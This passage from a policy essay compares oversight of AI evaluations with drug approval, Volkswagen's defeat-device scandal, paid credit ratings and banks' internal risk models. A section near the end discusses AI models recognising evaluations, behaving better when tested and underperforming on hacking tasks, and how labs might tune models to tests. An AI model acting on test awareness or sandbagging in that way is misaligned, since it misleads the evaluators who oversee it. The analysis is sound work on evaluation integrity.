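The FDA can refuse approval, so a company has to persuade it that a drug works and is safe enough. If the evidence proves invalid, the company has a strong reason to replace it. The EPA had similar leverage after IBT, because it could threaten to withdraw a pesticide's approval. By contrast, if AISI discovered a serious flaw in its tasks, it would have to repeat the work itself while the labs kept selling their models. The EU's AI Office is closer to the FDA's position because it has legal powers, but a lab doesn't need its approval before releasing a model.

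Drug applications in the United States normally include data on individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can repeat the company's analysis and try others. AISI is at least as well placed to reanalyze the tests it runs itself, since it has the full logs. For a lab's internal tests, AISI depends on what the lab chooses to share.

American law also requires companies to register most clinical trials publicly, which makes it harder to drop an unfavourable measure later without anyone noticing. A company can ask the FDA to assess a trial's design in advance, and the agency aims to reply within 45 days. An AI evaluator can't copy this completely, because a published hacking task could end up in a model's training data, whereas publishing a trial protocol doesn't change how patients respond to a drug. The evaluator could still publish the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring rule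 before a test while keeping the tasks secret.

Finally, FDA inspectors can visit a laboratory and examine its records. It isn't clear that AISI has a similar right to inspect its suppliers. Even the FDA has limited capacity for inspections. Its inspections office devoted 139 staff years to the drug review programme in 2025, down from 169 the year before, although the programme as a whole grew. The agency also lost about 3,500 posts in April 2025, and *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* warns that this may mean it can do fewer inspections.

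### Where the comparison breaks down

IBT ran its clients' tests and sent the government the results. AISI runs the tests itself on tasks a supplier built, so the supplier can't invent a model's score the way IBT invented blood values.

The human baseline is closer to IBT's work, because DSIT's contracts for cyber ranges required the supplier to provide it. Suppose six experts attempt a task, four give up, and the other two finish in five and seven hours. A supplier that reports only the average of six hours leaves out the four who gave up, much as IBT left out dead rats. AISI would need the record of every attempt to notice the omission.

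A flawed task can also do more damage than a flawed animal study. An IBT study usually concerned one chemical, whereas AISI may use the same task on every model it tests, including when it compares labs. But AISI could probably repair a task and rerun it within days if it still had access to the models, while replacing a two-year rat study takes at least two years.

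## Vehicle emissions tests and the laboratories that carmakers choose

European carmakers could choose both their laboratory and their regulator, whereas an American drug maker can choose only its laboratory. Before a company may sell a new model in the European Union, a national authority must certify that a prototype meets EU rules on safety and pollution. This is called type approval, and an approval from one EU country is valid in all the others. A carmaker could pick any of 28 national authorities, according to Transport & Environment (2016), a campaign group.

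A European Parliament inquiry, summarised in the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), found that carmakers chose and paid the laboratories that tested their cars. The authorities accredited these laboratories, known in EU law as technical services. Most tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories, where the companies could practise as often as they liked before the technical service came to witness the final run. The inquiry also found that the authorities and technical services made only the minimum checks the law required and earned a significant part of their income from fees. An authority or technical service that asked for more checks could lose the work to a less demanding one.

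From 1990 the EU used a fixed, public test called the New European Driving Cycle, in which a driver followed a set pattern of speeds with the car on rollers, covering 11 kilometres in 20 minutes. Carmakers found ways to improve their results, such as adjusting the brakes, choosing favourable tyres or disconnecting the alternator. Between 2001 and 2016, the official carbon dioxide emissions of the average new car fell from 170 to 118 grams per kilometre. Estimated emissions on the road fell only from 182 to 165, so the gap grew from 7 per cent to 40 per cent of the official figure. Paid laboratories may have let some doubtful practices through, but even a strict laboratory would have had to accept whatever the rules allowed.

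### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Diesel engines also emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm the lungs. In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. According to a criminal complaint summarised by Automotive Fleet, they realised they could not meet the stricter US standards due in 2007 and started work on software that could tell an official test from ordinary driving.

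An official test is easy to recognise because it always follows the same pattern of speeds, which no ordinary journey reproduces. When Volkswagen's software detected this pattern, it ran the emissions controls in full. At other times it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times as much NOx as the standard allowed, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. American law prohibits such software as a "defeat device".

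In 2014 Volkswagen improved how its software detected emissions tests. During a test, the car's wheels turn on rollers but the steering wheel stays still, so the company added the steering angle to the signs the software looked for. It told customers that the update would fix the faults behind their warranty claims. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) suggests that the update was partly meant to reduce wear on the emissions controls by making the cars spend less time in the clean mode.

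### The measurements in California

Researchers already knew that diesel cars were dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. In 2011 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that diesel cars exceeded the European NOx limits by an average of four to seven times on certain routes. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, wanted to know whether cars built to the tighter American standard did better. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000, according to the university's slides (2019).

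*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the engineers' tests of three diesel cars. Two came from rental agencies and one from a private owner, so no manufacturer had a chance to prepare them. Vehicles A and B had the same two-litre engine, but A stored NOx in a trap while B treated it with urea. Vehicle C was larger, with a three-litre engine, and also used urea.

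Each car carried a portable analyser that sampled its exhaust continuously. The engineers drove the cars on set routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and took Vehicle B to Seattle and back, nearly 4,000 kilometres in all. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, also tested A and B on the official American cycle in its certification laboratory. The table gives average NOx in milligrams per kilometre, against a limit of 43.

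| Test | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official cycle, CARB's laboratory | 22 | 16 | – |
| Los Angeles motorway | 614 | 344 | 48 |
| Central Los Angeles | 989 | 809 | 70 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1,505 | 671 | 409 |
| Central San Diego | 1,480 | 675 | – |
| Central San Francisco | – | 815 | 53 |

Vehicle A emitted roughly 15 to 35 times the limit and Vehicle B 5 to 20 times, depending on the route. Both passed easily in the laboratory. The university later confirmed that the two cars were Volkswagens (WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015)).

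The portable equipment can't explain the difference. When the engineers connected it to Vehicle B in CARB's laboratory, it measured 15 milligrams and the laboratory's instruments measured 18. Cold engines can't explain it either. Cold starts raise NOx, but the laboratory test included one, while the road tests began with warm engines.

The road measurements did not prove that anyone had cheated. Vehicle C also exceeded the limit about tenfold in the hills, but stayed near it elsewhere. Vehicle B met the standard on flat stretches of the Seattle trip while cruising at 120 km/h. Thompson and colleagues suggested several innocent explanations for Vehicle B's results, including a catalyst that was too small and a setting that used less urea so that drivers could refill it less often. They even took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that the two Volkswagens were "operating as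 intended", not suspecting that Volkswagen had programmed the cars to detect laboratory tests and lower their emissions during them.

### From the measurements to the notice

In October 2014, ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European data, for a total of 15 cars, 97 trips and 6,400 kilometres. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the European Commission's working group on road tests. People close to European regulation therefore had detailed evidence of the excess emissions almost a year before the scandal, but it was American regulators who pursued the cause.

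According to the university's slides, CARB continued the work after the study. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and, in December 2014, recalled cars for a software update. CARB tested updated cars the next year and found they still emitted too much on the road. CARB and the EPA then said they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In September 2015, the company admitted what it had done. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the university and the ICCT with raising the questions that led the regulators to the software.

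On 18 September the EPA issued a notice of violation. It covered four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen later said that 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The discovery needed both a different instrument, which measured emissions on the road, and a regulator with power over sales. CARB would otherwise have had no reason to doubt cars that passed in its own laboratory, and Volkswagen could have gone on offering technical excuses if sales of its 2016 models had not been under threat.

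Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and importing cars using false statements, according to the US Department of Justice. It paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and a civil penalty of $1.45 billion, on top of the cost of repairing cars or taking them off the road. In Europe, where most of the cars were, no EU member state had fined a carmaker under type-approval law by February 2019. Some used other laws instead. Volkswagen agreed to pay €1 billion to the German state of Lower Saxony, and the Dutch consumer authority fined it €450,000, the maximum Dutch fine for unfair commercial practices.

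### Two separate faults

Volkswagen's deception succeeded in California because its software was designed to recognise the test cycle that CARB used, not because carmakers paid European laboratories. CARB is a public regulator, it ran the test in its own building, and its staff had no reason to favour the company. Repeating the same test would not have exposed the software. The EPA re-runs about 15 per cent of carmakers' tests, choosing some at random and others because they look risky. Such a back-check, a repeat measurement by someone other than the first examiner, can catch a carmaker that misreports its results, but not a car that lowers its emissions whenever it is on the rollers.

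European laboratories and authorities depended on carmakers, which did a different kind of harm by leaving them little reason to look beyond the official test. Transport & Environment's *See, hear, speak no evil* summarises evidence that German, Italian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities gave to the European Parliament's inquiry. None had checked how cars behaved outside the official test. Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter rules, but the inquiry also found that authorities did not check for defeat devices. When eight countries retested diesels after the scandal, almost all recent models exceeded the NOx limits on the road, sometimes by more than ten times.

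CARB's laboratory was independent, but it still passed Volkswagen's cars because its test was predictable. An unpredictable test could also fail if a laboratory that depended on carmakers accepted a specially prepared car or overlooked an awkward result. The EU's reforms did more to fix the test than to reduce laboratories' dependence on carmakers.

### Changing the test

The EU replaced its laboratory cycle with a longer and faster one, which became compulsory for all new cars in September 2018. The new cycle lasts 30 minutes, covers 23 kilometres and narrows some of the old loopholes. But it is still a fixed driving pattern, run on rollers, so in principle software could recognise it too.

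The road test addresses that problem better. Testers fit portable equipment to the car and drive it in traffic through towns, on rural roads and on motorways. The car has to stay within the NOx limit over the whole trip and also over the urban part. Because traffic, weather and gradients vary, it is hard for software to distinguish the test from an ordinary journey.

The limit on the road is looser than the 80 milligrams per kilometre that applies to diesels in the laboratory. The European Commission first proposed 128, but the EU settled on 168 for a transitional period. From January 2021 the limit for all new diesel cars was 114.4, which is 43 per cent above the laboratory limit to allow for the lower accuracy of portable equipment.

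The test also excludes aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C. The European Court of Auditors warned that carmakers might design cars to be clean within these limits and let NOx stay high outside them. Since May 2016, carmakers have had to declare their emissions strategies, including any that change the controls under particular conditions, and an undeclared strategy counts as a breach. A dishonest company could still leave something out, but the authority no longer has to prove what the software was for.

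Within about a week of sending Volkswagen a notice of violation, the US EPA told manufacturers that it would add checks for defeat devices to its own confirmatory tests, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

### Changing who checks

Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, gave public bodies more testing to do. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 it registers, with a minimum of five a year, and at least a fifth of those tests must cover exhaust emissions. The Netherlands registered 455,158 cars and vans in 2016, so it would have had to test 11 vehicles, only three of them for emissions. The officials who check cars on the market must also be strictly separate from those who approve new models.

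Under related rules on road emissions, each authority must select models it has approved and test cars already in use, usually three to ten per model. The Commission expected the French, Spanish and Luxembourg authorities each to check about five models a year. Its Joint Research Centre planned to test 40 to 50 models a year, slightly more than the EPA's average of 40 between 2009 and 2013.

These checks help with both faults because the examiner doesn't depend on the carmaker's fees and can test the car in ways the company didn't expect. Their weakness is that they cover few cars.

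The regulation also tightened supervision of the laboratories. The Commission can examine how national authorities appoint and monitor technical services, and authorities from two other countries may review the same procedures. This peer review is optional where a national accreditation body supervises the laboratories. Audits can uncover sloppy or lenient work, but the laboratories still depend on carmakers for business.

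If a car breaks the rules, the Commission can now suspend or withdraw its approval, order a recall and fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. For a model with 100,000 cars on the road, the fine could reach €3 billion. But the Commission can't impose a fine if a member state already has, so it seems a lenient national fine could protect a company from a larger one.

### Who pays the laboratory

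The Commission's original proposal of January 2016 would also have stopped laboratories from charging carmakers directly. Carmakers would instead have paid fees to the national authorities, which would have covered the laboratories' costs. The industry would still have paid for the tests, but a laboratory would have had less to fear from an unhappy carmaker.

Negotiators apparently dropped this part of the proposal. The European Court of Auditors lists nine weaknesses that the Parliament's inquiry identified, with the Commission's response to each. The responses include new tests, checks on cars in use and oversight of the authorities, but none changes who chooses or pays the laboratory. An assessment of reform options published by EU Monitor had listed variation in the strictness and quality of technical services as one of the problems to solve.

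Campaigners wanted to go further. Transport & Environment called for an independent EU regulator that would test cars on the road. German environmental groups suggested letting carmakers declare their own results and having an independent authority verify them on the road. That would resemble the American system, where manufacturers test their own cars without a witness. The ICCT argues that this can work when later checks and penalties are strong enough to deter false results.

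### Emissions since the reforms

The early evidence on new cars is encouraging. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car on sale in Germany had passed the road test, emitting no more than 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Earlier diesels averaged about 800 on the road if built to the Euro 5 standard and 450 if built to Euro 6. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the new cars' results come from a test with known boundaries. Still, the difference is large, and carmakers could achieve it only by fitting more effective equipment, such as the urea systems.

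The results were poor for cars already on the road. Volkswagen recalled more than 8 million cars in the EU, but most recalls by Volkswagen and other companies only changed the software. Motoring clubs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland tested nine recalled cars on a motorway cycle and found that NOx emissions had fallen by an average of 25 per cent but still averaged 590 milligrams per kilometre. Adding or replacing equipment can cut NOx by 60 to 95 per cent but costs much more. In the United States, Volkswagen had to bring its cars below the legal limit or scrap them.

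The regulation also lets recognised outside groups run tests that can lead to enforcement, though portable equipment costs about €80,000, which may deter many of them. Measuring exhaust from the roadside as cars pass is cheaper. It is less accurate but good enough to find the worst offenders, and the carmaker cannot prepare for it, nor can the car adjust its emissions in advance. *Real-world NOX emissions from diesel pickup trucks in the United States* (Meyer and Bernard, 2024) used roadside measurements to study a group of vehicles that emitted more than 140,000 tons of NOx in 2020.

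### AI models that recognise a test

Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time in AISI's tests, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators, but a model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Recognising a test may not change how the model behaves. In 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, however, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse. Models can also mistake real systems for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

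A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test, or performs below its ability on a hacking task, would look safer than it is. AISI could get that misleading result even from tasks its own staff had written, so replacing Irregular with a supplier that has no lab customers would remove a conflict of interest without solving this problem. Held-out tasks, kept from anyone who could train a model on them, prevent a model from reproducing memorised answers but not from detecting that it is being tested. A shared supplier could make its tests easier to detect if its environments had recognisable patterns that models had already encountered in the labs' own tests.

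The closest equivalent of the California road measurements would be to compare a model's test results with how it behaves for real customers. Once a model is public, AISI can use it through an ordinary account, much as the engineers rented their cars. But the lab owns most records of what a model does for its customers, and before release there are no customers to observe.

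## Credit ratings that issuers paid for and public rules relied on

A credit rating is a private firm's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for a debt already in default. Ratings of BBB− or higher count as investment grade, and lower ratings are speculative, or "junk". Three agencies, Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch, dominate the business. The borrower that issues the bond usually pays for the rating, and investors can read it for free.

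The FDA makes its own decision after reading a manufacturer's studies, but financial rules used the rating agencies' grades directly. A new grade could change what a bank or pension fund was allowed to own, even if no official had looked at the bond.

### How ratings entered the rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires brokers to keep enough liquid assets to pay what they owe. In 1975 it began using credit ratings to decide how much a broker had to set aside against the bonds it held, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). The SEC accepted ratings only from "nationally recognized" agencies, a term it never defined. It recognized the three big agencies at once and added only four more by 2000.

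Other regulators tied their own rules to ratings. Many pension funds and money market funds may hold only investment-grade bonds, and insurers need more capital for bonds with lower ratings. Under an American rule of 2001, a bank needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of mortgage securities with a AAA or AA rating, and $8 if the rating was BBB. If it simply kept ordinary home loans it needed about $4, so a bank could more than halve its capital by exchanging the loans for highly rated securities made from similar loans. (Regulators later let large banks use their own risk models too.)

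These rules made a high rating valuable even if it was wrong. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that modern ratings could have large effects without conveying any information about risk, because regulated investors have to act on them. A Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, concluded that the rules pressured agencies to issue top ratings, since issuers needed those ratings to sell to banks and other regulated buyers.

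### Charging the issuer

The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they switched to charging issuers. One explanation, cited in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011), is that cheap photocopying had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. By 2008 S&P charged companies up to 0.0425 per cent of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could bring in as much as $212,500.

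Moody's started charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this four-year gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher on average until S&P also began charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared. Because both agencies were rating the same bonds, a general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain the change.

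S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. That saved $51,000 a year in 1974, which implies a typical bond of about $51 million.

Jiang and colleagues found that after S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose only for bonds that probably paid higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade. Issuers who pay may also show an agency confidential information, which could have led S&P to raise some ratings, but better information would not obviously favour those bonds. The study covers one switch by one firm half a century ago, though few other studies isolate the effect of payment so well. The effect it found was real but fairly small, and much too small to account for what happened to mortgage securities.

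### Securities designed to fit a model

A bank that builds a mortgage security can swap the loans in it until the rating agency's model produces the rating the bank wants, whereas a manufacturer can't easily rearrange its business to get a better rating.

Suppose a bank pools $100 million of home loans and sells claims on the repayments in layers, called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses. If the rating agency's model estimates $20 million of losses in a severe downturn, the top $80 million can get a AAA rating, because the tranches below would absorb those losses. If the bank finds loans that lower the model's estimate to $15 million, it can sell another $5 million as AAA.

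The new loans need not be any safer. If the model looked only at the borrowers' average credit score, a pool split evenly between excellent and very poor borrowers would get the same result as a pool of middling borrowers, although more of its loans would probably default. If losses then reached $25 million, investors in the enlarged AAA tranche would lose $10 million instead of $5 million.

Some issuers reverse-engineered the agencies' models to get better ratings, according to the Congressional Research Service, which also notes that the models lacked data from relevant periods of falling house prices. The agencies had little time to look for such weaknesses, because American issuance of mortgage-backed securities without government backing grew from $126 billion in 2000 to $1,145 billion in 2006. An SEC inspection found that none of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures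 for rating these securities, HousingWire reported.

Tranches below AAA were harder to sell, so banks pooled them and divided the pool into tranches again. The top layer of this new pool, called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), could also be rated AAA. Suppose a CDO contains ten tranches, each with a 5 per cent chance of failing, and its top layer loses money only if at least four fail. If the failures are independent, the top layer loses money about one time in 1,000. But if all ten depend on national house prices and fail together, it loses money one time in 20. The rating depended heavily on how closely the agency thought the failures were linked, which was hard to estimate from years when prices had risen.

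Issuers could also shop for ratings, by asking several agencies how much of a pool they would rate AAA and then hiring the most generous. Such shopping distorts the published ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies estimate severe losses at $18 million, $20 million and $22 million, investors will see only the lowest estimate. A rejected agency could seldom publish a dissenting view, because the issuer could withhold the information it needed. Ordinary companies could not avoid an unfavorable rating this way, Becker and Milbourn explain, because S&P and Moody's rated essentially all publicly issued corporate bonds whether or not the company paid.

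The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government, found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that in 2007 and 2008 Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured products, the general name for such securities, and that nearly a third of those tranches had been AAA. The commission concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. It blamed flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few staff and resources, and weak public oversight.

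### The agencies' defence

Witt (2010), a former Moody's manager, accepts some of the blame but argues that critics gave the agencies far more than they deserved. Moody's failed to see how large the housing bubble was, but so did almost every other major market participant.

What investors eventually received gives this defence some support. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) followed payments on American mortgage securities to the end of 2013 and found that those rated AAA "did ok" on average. A downgrade means that an agency now expects more risk, and many downgraded securities still paid most of what they owed. But the study does not cover the CDOs built from mortgage securities, and an average can hide severe losses on some securities. A downgrade could also hurt a bank long before any loss, because under the 2001 rule a fall from AAA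 to BBB multiplied the capital the bank had to hold against a security by five.

Issuers also paid the same agencies to rate corporate bonds, but those ratings reportedly proved much more reliable. So payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation. Corporate bonds had a longer record for the agencies to learn from, and companies had fewer ways to design their debt to suit a rating model or prevent an unwelcome rating.

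The agencies also say they protect their reputations because investors would ignore a rater known to be lenient. Becker and Milbourn cite research by Covitz and Harrison finding that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. But reputation works slowly, since many corporate bonds get their first rating 10 or even 20 years before they mature. An agency will give up fees today to stay credible only if it expects credibility to bring in enough business later.

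Structured products weakened that incentive because rating them leniently was very profitable in the short term. Rating these products reportedly provided 53 per cent of Moody's revenue in early 2007.

### Whether more agencies help

Policymakers often proposed more competition as a remedy. Becker and Milbourn tested the idea on corporate bonds by checking whether S&P's and Moody's ratings changed more in industries where Fitch had gained more market share. Fitch's share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but the growth was uneven. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in property, but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air transport, shipping, trucking and pipelines.

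Ratings changed for the worse as Fitch's market share grew. A typical increase of 14 percentage points was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after Becker and Milbourn allowed for differences between companies. For individual bonds, the figure was only about one in 17. The effect was larger for companies with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

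The ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch's share was low, companies with junk ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with investment-grade ratings, but only 2.2 times as likely where its share was high. Companies' accounts predicted default as well as before in the high-share industries, so default itself did not seem harder to predict there.

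Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition reduced the future profits S&P and Moody's could expect from a good reputation, so the two agencies had less reason to protect it. Ratings shopping is a less likely cause, since companies could not avoid being rated by either agency.

*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the link between Fitch's market share and ratings and found none after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Results from other markets also vary. Becker and Milbourn mention a study of insurers in which ratings became more informative when a second agency entered. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings of government debt rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after the smaller agency DBRS did. It also found that closer regulation weakened the tendency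 to inflate ratings.

The evidence gives little reason to expect that more rating agencies will make ratings independent, though it doesn't establish that competition usually makes ratings worse. Agencies that compete for an issuer's business have a reason to please the issuer. Competition might reward accuracy if investors chose the agency instead.

The public rules would distort ratings even if investors paid for them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a small American agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some regulated investors want those bonds but face higher capital requirements if the rating is low, so they, like issuers, benefit from a lenient rating.

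### Taking ratings out of American rules

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness. Most have reportedly done so. But when the Federal Reserve set up emergency lending to companies in early 2020, it required borrowers to have an investment-grade rating from a major agency. It was in a hurry and had no equally convenient substitute.

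The change did little to reduce the big agencies' dominance. The three still issue about 95 per cent of outstanding ratings. One reason may be that many private contracts and investment guidelines name particular agencies. The GAO, Congress's audit office, identified this as a barrier to newcomers in 2010. It is harder to tell whether the change made ratings more accurate, because the law introduced several other reforms at the same time, including annual inspections and disclosure rules.

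The agencies defeated one of those reforms. Dodd-Frank exposed them to the same legal liability as accountants for misstatements in securities offering documents. In 2010 all three refused to let issuers print their ratings in the documents for asset-backed securities. Issuers could not sell these securities without including the ratings, so the market faced a shutdown. The SEC waived the requirement to include them, and the waiver was still in force in 2024.

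### A public board to assign raters

A more direct remedy would stop issuers from choosing their rater. During the Dodd-Frank debate, Senator Al Franken proposed a board that would assign an agency to give each new structured product its first rating. The issuer would still pay, but an agency could not win the work by promising a better rating.

Congress left the proposal out of the final law, but told the SEC to study the idea and authorised the agency to set up an assignment system. GAO's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2012) identified seven alternative ways to pay raters, none of which had been put into practice. Slightly more of the comments sent to the SEC opposed all the alternatives than supported the board. Opponents worried about the cost and about replacing one set of conflicts with another.

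In December 2012 the SEC's study set out three options. The law firm Orrick summarised them as an assignment system, changes to an existing programme for sharing data with agencies the issuer hasn't hired, and other ways of paying for ratings. The study recommended a roundtable as the next step. The SEC then chose not to write rules for an assignment system.

One objection was that issuers could still hire other agencies for extra ratings. That would weaken the reform, but investors would still have one rating from an agency the issuer had not chosen, and could ask why the others were higher. Deciding how the board should divide the work among agencies is harder. No agency gains by being accurate if all get equal shares, but a board that rewards accuracy may have to wait years for enough defaults to judge the ratings.

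Conflicts of interest remain common. In its 2024 report on the rating agencies, the SEC listed nine cases in which they had failed to manage conflicts adequately.

### Rotation and disclosure in Europe

The EU limited how long an issuer could keep the same agency, and some evidence supports this. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had higher ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors paid less for those companies' bonds, which suggests they were partly aware of this.

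The EU's Regulation 462/2013 requires a rating agency to take a break after four years, but only from rating repackaged securities such as CDOs. The regulation also requires issuers of structured products to hire at least two agencies, and it required them to publish information about the underlying loans, which could help other agencies form a view without being hired. In 2019 a new law replaced that disclosure rule with its own and banned most new repackaged securities. The rotation rule therefore applied to few products, and its effect is hard to measure. Even a broader rule might achieve little with three dominant agencies, since an issuer that had to leave one could choose between the other two.

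### The comparison with AI tests

No British law attaches consequences to a model's test score, so a lab gains no legal advantage by scoring just below a threshold. It would gain one if the government required extra safeguards above a certain score. In the United States, CAISI's work on AI that federal agencies buy may create a milder incentive of this kind. Paying the test builder with public money wouldn't remove a lab's incentive to score on the favorable side of a threshold.

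To do that, a lab would need something close to the test. Irregular's SOLVE method would help little, because it rates tasks, not models. With the tasks themselves, or similar ones from the same firm, the lab could train and retest its model until it got the score it wanted, much as issuers adjusted their pools of loans.

Labs can't shop among AISI's suppliers, because AISI hires them. Under the EU's code of practice, labs pick the outside evaluators whose reports go to the AI Office, so a lab could in principle approach three and hire the most lenient. The AI Office could reduce that risk by assigning the evaluator. The objection about extra ratings would matter less here than it did for bonds, because if one evaluator shows that a model can break into a network, a second evaluator's failure to reproduce the attack doesn't invalidate the finding.

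Reputation is a weaker check on AI test builders than on rating agencies. When a AAA bond defaults, anyone can look up who rated it, but outsiders can't trace a misleading AISI score to the firm that built the task. AISI could track which firm built each task, but it may find it hard to impose strict terms on a firm it can't replace. It built its advanced hacking tasks with just two firms, and the SEC backed down on liability even though it had three agencies to deal with.

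## Bank supervisors, banks' own models and hired consultants

Bank regulators have relied on credit ratings, which at least came from outside the banks, and also on risk estimates that banks made themselves. A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, which takes losses before depositors or taxpayers do. In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II began letting banks use their own models to work out how much capital they needed.

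### Banks that estimate their own risk

Under the older, standard method, an unsecured loan to a company normally has a risk weight of 100 per cent, and the bank needs capital equal to 8 per cent of the weighted amount. A €10 million loan therefore needs €800,000 of capital, however safe the borrower is. Under the model-based method, the bank estimates the chance that the borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight. The table applies the Basel II formula to a €10 million loan with two and a half years to run, assuming a default would cost the bank 45 per cent of the loan.

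| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 92% | €739,000 |
| 0.50% | 70% | €557,000 |
| 0.10% | 30% | €237,000 |
| 0.05% | 20% | €157,000 |

A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's chance of default from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent frees €182,000 of capital, though the loan is as risky as before. Halving the estimate cuts the capital requirement by a quarter at the top of the table and by a third at the bottom. It is also hard to show that any single estimate was wrong, because a borrower with a 0.5 per cent chance of default will occasionally default.

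Regulators had a good reason to accept this. The flat charge encouraged banks to lend to the riskier of two borrowers, who would pay more interest while the bank held the same capital. Supervisors also had to approve each model before a bank could use it to calculate its capital requirement. But *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) notes that many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

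Their study uses the German central bank's register of large loans up to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 applied to use their own models, and these made about half the loans. They moved their loans to the new method one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, therefore, a bank's own estimates determined how much capital it had to hold for some of its loans but not for others. Many firms had borrowed from two of these banks, only one of which had so far moved its loan to the new method. Both banks were estimating the firm's chance of default in the next year.

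Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of default risk for the same firm in the same year were 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold. That reduced the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent. If the formula had used actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital across all the loans under the new method, an increase of 76 per cent. An earlier version of the paper put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

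Several findings count against the explanation that a bad recession took the banks by surprise. Loans under the standard method at the same banks showed no such underestimate. The banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the risk. The underestimate was also largest where a low estimate helped the bank most, such as at banks short of capital. The order of approval doesn't explain it either, because banks had to start with models that had performed well.

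When a portfolio moved to the new method, risk estimates for existing borrowers barely changed, and the worst underestimates were for loans made afterwards. Banks therefore do not seem to have simply lowered the estimates on their old loans. Behn and colleagues think the new rule changed what banks wanted from their models, and the models then became worse at measuring risk. They do not allege fraud. Supervisors had approved the models based on their earlier record, from a time when banks gained nothing from a low estimate.

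The effect was weaker for firms that had a credit rating. The bank may have been more careful with these firms because a supervisor could compare its estimate with the rating. Only 0.1 per cent of the firms had a rating, so this is weak evidence.

Regulators continued to let banks use internal models but limited how much banks could gain from them. Once the later Basel III rules fully apply, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5 per cent of what they would be under the standard method.

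### The Federal Reserve's own models

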